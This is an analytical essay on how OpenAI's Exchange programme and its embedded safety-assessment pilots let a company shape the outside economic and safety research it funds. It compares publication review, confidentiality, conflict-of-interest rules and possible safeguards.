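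Anthropic started its Economic Futures programme in 2025, a year before the Exchange. It offered researchers $10,000 to $50,000, plus $5,000 in Claude credits, and asked them to share their findings within six months. Anthropic planned to make 20 to 50 grants, according to Semafor's *Anthropic launches new effort to study AI's economic impact*. It had stopped taking applications by mid-2026. The grants were smaller than OpenAI's, but Anthropic also regularly publishes data on how people use Claude. Economists can use those data without a grant or contract, if they are detailed enough for the question being studied.

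## Where a company can influence the research it supports

Economists in the Exchange depend on OpenAI from application to publication, and the company could influence their work at every step without anyone falsifying a result. By contrast, economists who use Anthropic's published data need nothing more from Anthropic. OpenAI's request for proposals, published in June 2026, gives the fullest public account of the Exchange's terms, which are preliminary.

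### Questions and researchers

The first criterion OpenAI listed for judging proposals was relevance to its economics team's priority questions. Every applicant also had to name an approved measure of how people use OpenAI's tools and explain how it would help. This is reasonable because OpenAI knows what its records can show, and an outsider could waste months on a question that can't be answered with them.

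The requirement also favours questions about use, which may not matter most to workers. Pamela Mishkin, who once led OpenAI's economists and left the company in May 2026, made this point to The Washington Post. Tiku (2026) reports in *Why tech companies are poaching top economists* that she had pushed OpenAI to share usage data but thought it a poor guide to job losses. A worker's conversations with ChatGPT do not show whether an AI agent is about to replace that worker.

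Applicants also had to list which analyses, outputs, places and groups of people their project would cover and which it would not. These limits protect users by stopping researchers from searching records without a specific purpose, but they become a problem when researchers find something unexpected. Suppose a team has approval to measure how much time small firms save, and it notices that the heaviest users have stopped advertising junior jobs. If hiring was out of scope, the team would probably need OpenAI's agreement to investigate.

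OpenAI also chooses the researchers. Its criteria include rigour, feasibility and the potential to produce credible outside evidence, and none of these favours researchers who are optimistic about AI. But a sponsor can bias a body of research through its choice of researchers, even if all of them are honest. Economists who expect AI to create jobs tend to design different studies from those who expect it to destroy them, so a company that mostly funded the first group would get more optimistic papers without asking for any changes. Nobody outside OpenAI can check for this bias without seeing the proposals it rejected.

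### Data and early results

The best reason to work with OpenAI is to get access to records that nobody else holds, but the company also has a duty to protect the people in those records. Researchers in the Exchange see approved data under a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids them to reveal anything the company classes as confidential.

OpenAI did not define "confidential" in the request for proposals. In 2025 it published extracts from its contracts with outside safety testers, in *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing*. In one extract, confidential information includes the testers' own work and the terms of the contract. Under a definition that broad, an economist might need permission even to tell readers what the restrictions were, though the Exchange's contracts may be narrower.

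Meta's collaboration with outside academics to study Facebook and Instagram in the 2020 US election is a useful precedent. Michael Wagner, a professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, observed it as independent rapporteur. In *Independence by permission* (2023), he judged the research trustworthy but did not recommend the arrangement as a model, because the academics were independent only by Meta's permission. Meta's employees handled the raw data. The Exchange is better in this respect because visiting researchers do their own analysis, but OpenAI still decides which data they can analyse.

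Researchers must also show OpenAI's economists their intermediate findings, which could prevent errors. For example, if OpenAI had changed how it counted business accounts, an outsider might mistake the change for a jump in adoption, but a company economist would catch the error.

The company also learns of an unwelcome result while the researcher can still change the analysis. An empirical paper involves dozens of defensible choices, such as which firms to leave out or which months to compare. If OpenAI's staff questioned only the results they disliked, those results would be more likely to change, even if every question was fair. OpenAI suggests "design lock" as one milestone, which would help if it means that researchers fix their analysis plan before they see any results. OpenAI does not explain the term or promise to publish the plans.

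### What "coordinated with OpenAI" means

OpenAI promises that researchers will "retain independence in study design and analysis", but publication "will be coordinated with OpenAI" to ensure accuracy, privacy, legal compliance and "appropriate context". Researchers must use an "agreed OpenAI review path", and applicants had to describe what their project would contribute to "approved public communication".

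These terms don't explicitly give OpenAI a veto. Coordination could mean no more than a few weeks' notice and a list of suggested corrections. But OpenAI gives researchers no right to publish over its objection, sets no deadline for its review and names nobody to settle a dispute. The word "approved" suggests that OpenAI can refuse a paper, though it may only describe papers that have been through the review.

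"Appropriate context" is the vaguest of the four purposes. If a study found that freelance writers lost income after their clients adopted ChatGPT, OpenAI might reasonably ask the researchers to mention that the sample was small. It might also ask for a page on the jobs AI creates, and hold up the paper until they wrote one. Both requests would be for context. A finding could also stay private without anyone blocking it, because a memo satisfies the requirement for a written output.

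OpenAI has been more explicit with safety testers. One of the 2025 contract extracts requires them to submit publications for "review and approval in writing", while another exempts results on models already available to the public. METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told readers of its evaluation of the model GPT-5.6 Sol that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post.

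A company's review does not always change a study's conclusions. METR (2025) reported that OpenAI's review had not altered its conclusions about GPT-5, or about the company's risk testing for gpt-oss, a model that anyone can download. But OpenAI did ask METR to cut one reference from the gpt-oss post. While discussing how OpenAI had followed up one of its recommendations, METR had compared a published OpenAI paper with an earlier draft, and OpenAI considers drafts confidential. This removed a piece of evidence about OpenAI's own conduct, and readers know about the cut only because METR was able to mention it.

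### Newer terms for safety assessors

OpenAI's terms for safety work became more specific in late 2026. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that, under principles OpenAI published in September, developers would get time to fix problems before assessors published them and could request redactions. In November, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce agreed to place staff inside OpenAI or work closely with its researchers. The protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* cover the disclosure of conflicts of interest, cooling-off periods and the timing of publication. A cooling-off period is normally a wait before someone can move between a company and an organisation that checks it. The Exchange's request for proposals has no rules on conflicts of interest or cooling-off periods.

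Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, described its own terms in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. They answer several questions that the Exchange's terms leave open:

| | Exchange (June 2026) | Transluce's six-week pilot (November 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Money | Grant and monthly payment | No payment; OpenAI covers computing costs and equipment |
| Choice of people | OpenAI selects the projects | OpenAI must approve Transluce's staff |
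| Control of the text | Not stated | Transluce |
| What OpenAI can keep out | Not stated | It can request redaction of non-public information; no results on internal-only models |
| Telling readers about limits | Not stated | Transluce can report refused access and restrictions that affected its conclusions |
| Disputes | Not stated | OpenAI's executives or a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

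The committee will also receive Transluce's findings without redactions.

Apollo Research, which tests whether models deceive their developers, has a protection that would suit economists well. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential material, "but not simply because a finding is unfavorable", according to Apollo's summary, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI can still ask Apollo to remove the evidence behind a conclusion, but Apollo can then explain how the redaction affects its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) describes this right as essential.

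Clear terms do not guarantee wide access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised assessors "employee-like access" in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors could ask to speak to more staff and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

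OpenAI has more reason to keep safety assessors' evidence secret than most economic research, because the assessors handle unreleased models and security systems. Economists mainly need to protect users' privacy and some commercial information. Oddly, the safety assessors have a clearer published right than the economists to explain what they had to leave out.

### Hopes of future access or a job

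A researcher who wants more data next year has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if nobody there mentions it. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, raises this problem with AEF-1, a standard for independent AI evaluations that Transluce will use to document its working conditions. He criticises the standard because its employment check misses pending offers, and he imagines an evaluator who gets a lucrative job offer from the company during an assessment. This hypothetical example explains the incentive but is not evidence of how often evaluators give in to it.

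Tiku reported that between May and July 2026, Google hired the economist Alexander Imas, and Anthropic hired Chad Jones and Anton Korinek. All three are on leave from their universities. Stephen Casper, a professor at Harvard's Kennedy School, told her that the prospect of such jobs can narrow what researchers study and recommend. He said most people on his old floor at MIT had some idea of one day working for Anthropic.

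Brad Carson, who chairs a political action committee backed by Anthropic, said that former academics had sent him policy papers their new employers would not let them publish. He did not name the firms, so his claim is hard to check. Molly Kinder, who runs an organisation that studies AI and work, expected the new recruits to push their companies to release more data, but thought the public would lose out if they could not speak freely. Jack Clark of Anthropic has said that the company's research gives the world better data even when the findings reflect badly on AI.

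Assessors disagree about whether taking a company's money increases its influence over their work. Transluce accepts no payment for its pilot. Apollo Research generally asks for a fair market fee, according to its *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), but refuses fees that depend on the result and removes staff with a financial interest in the company from the work. It also turns down other grants from companies it assesses. OpenAI stated in 2025 that it never ties safety testers' pay to their results. Its request for proposals for the Exchange contains no such statement, though nothing in it suggests that a grant depends on a favourable finding.

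### What former OpenAI staff have reported

Miles Brundage, who had helped write several versions of OpenAI's publication rules, left the company in October 2024 and wrote that the constraints "have become too much" for him. He found it hard to publish on every topic he thought important because OpenAI had become so prominent and reviewed its publications from so many angles. He called some constraints reasonable for a company and did not accuse OpenAI of burying a particular finding. He was sure that working there had biased him to some degree, despite his efforts to be impartial.

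Tom Cunningham, a member of the economics team and co-author of *How People Use ChatGPT*, made a more direct complaint when he left in September 2025. In a farewell message, he described a tension between doing serious research and acting as OpenAI's "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025), which relayed an investigation by the magazine WIRED. At least one other member of the team had left, and some sources thought OpenAI had become more reluctant to publish work on harms such as job losses. The account rests largely on anonymous sources. METR's staff profile, *Tom Cunningham*, confirms that he was on the team and now works for METR, but does not confirm why he left.

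OpenAI denied suppressing research. Its spokesperson, Rob Friedlander, said the company had expanded its economic research since hiring its chief economist and that the work covered disruption as well as benefits. His statement doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a team can publish more papers and still hold some back.

Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied to staff in an internal message that he did not want the company to avoid hard subjects, but that people expect it to "take agency for the outcomes" because it puts AI into the world. He may have meant that OpenAI should work on the problems its research reveals. But if he meant that it should have a solution before it publishes research showing a problem, the policy would delay bad news more than good news.

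Brundage and Cunningham were OpenAI employees, while a professor in the Exchange keeps a university job if the collaboration ends badly and can talk about it publicly, within the limits of the contract. But OpenAI also reviews the professor's paper, and anyone there who was nervous about an employee's finding on job losses would probably be nervous about the same finding from an outsider.

### Trust and "GPTs are GPTs"

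A study's ties to a company can reduce readers' trust in it, even if the company never interferes. In *The Conflict-of-Interest Discount in the Marketplace of Ideas*, Barrios and co-authors used survey experiments to show that people trust an economics paper less when its authors have a conflict of interest. These results suggest that many readers would trust *GPTs are GPTs* less because most of its authors were affiliated with OpenAI.

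Readers can judge this study better by its method and caveats than by who employed its authors. The team published both in enough detail for later researchers to repeat the ratings with other models. It is also unclear which result OpenAI would have preferred, because a high score makes the model look useful but can also alarm people about their jobs.

Openness does less to limit a company's influence on the choice of question. The team asked how much time the models could save, which naturally interests a technology company, and not who would gain or lose. Wagner's concern about permission also applies, since the team needed OpenAI's consent to use GPT-4 before its release. It applies far more to *How People Use ChatGPT*, because outsiders can't re-examine the ChatGPT records without OpenAI's agreement, while anyone can now repeat the team's ratings of job tasks with a newer model.

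### Safeguards and their costs

A guaranteed right to publish would remove the main ambiguity in the Exchange's terms. A contract could, for example, give OpenAI 30 days to point out errors and remove personal data, and then let the researcher decide whether to publish. The company would risk a mistaken paper being published using its data, and it might respond by approving only data that could not embarrass it.

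A deadline would help even without that right, because a long delay can make a finding about a fast-changing technology useless. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, recommends that safety assessors publish detailed reports at least every quarter. Economic studies need longer, but a contract could still set a deadline.

Researchers could also state whether a company removed anything important to their conclusions. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, METR said that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions except where the report noted it. Such a statement takes almost no effort to write. It tells readers whether important material was removed, though they have to take METR's word for it.

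Preregistration requires researchers to publish their analysis plan before they see the results, which makes later changes easy to spot. If OpenAI published the plans for every project in the Exchange, people could also notice when a project never led to a paper. But preregistration limits flexibility, because economists working with unfamiliar records often find the best question only after looking at them, and they would then have to present their findings on it as exploratory.

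Sharing the data would let other economists check the results, but removing enough detail to protect users' privacy may make the study impossible to reproduce. A compromise would be to let approved researchers rerun the analysis in a secure facility. This would cost money, and it would add little independence if OpenAI decided who could enter.

Researchers with outside funding don't depend on the company's money. Schmidt Sciences' *AI at Work* offers early-career economists and other social scientists, including graduate students, up to $200,000 for experiments on AI in the workplace, well above what the Exchange pays for a full year. Five outside partners, including Erik Brynjolfsson's Stanford Digital Economy Lab, helped shape the 2026 programme and identify promising applicants, so the funder does not set the questions alone. However, Schmidt Sciences has its own ties to the industry,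 since former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife Wendy founded it.

The bigger limitation of a Schmidt grant is that it does not come with ChatGPT records, so its researchers have to find employers willing to run an experiment or get data from elsewhere. The 2025 projects include a trial of AI support for unemployed young people in South Africa and a study of workers' outcomes using linked employer and employee records. Neither kind of study requires an AI company's usage records, and both can measure what happens to workers more directly than those records could.
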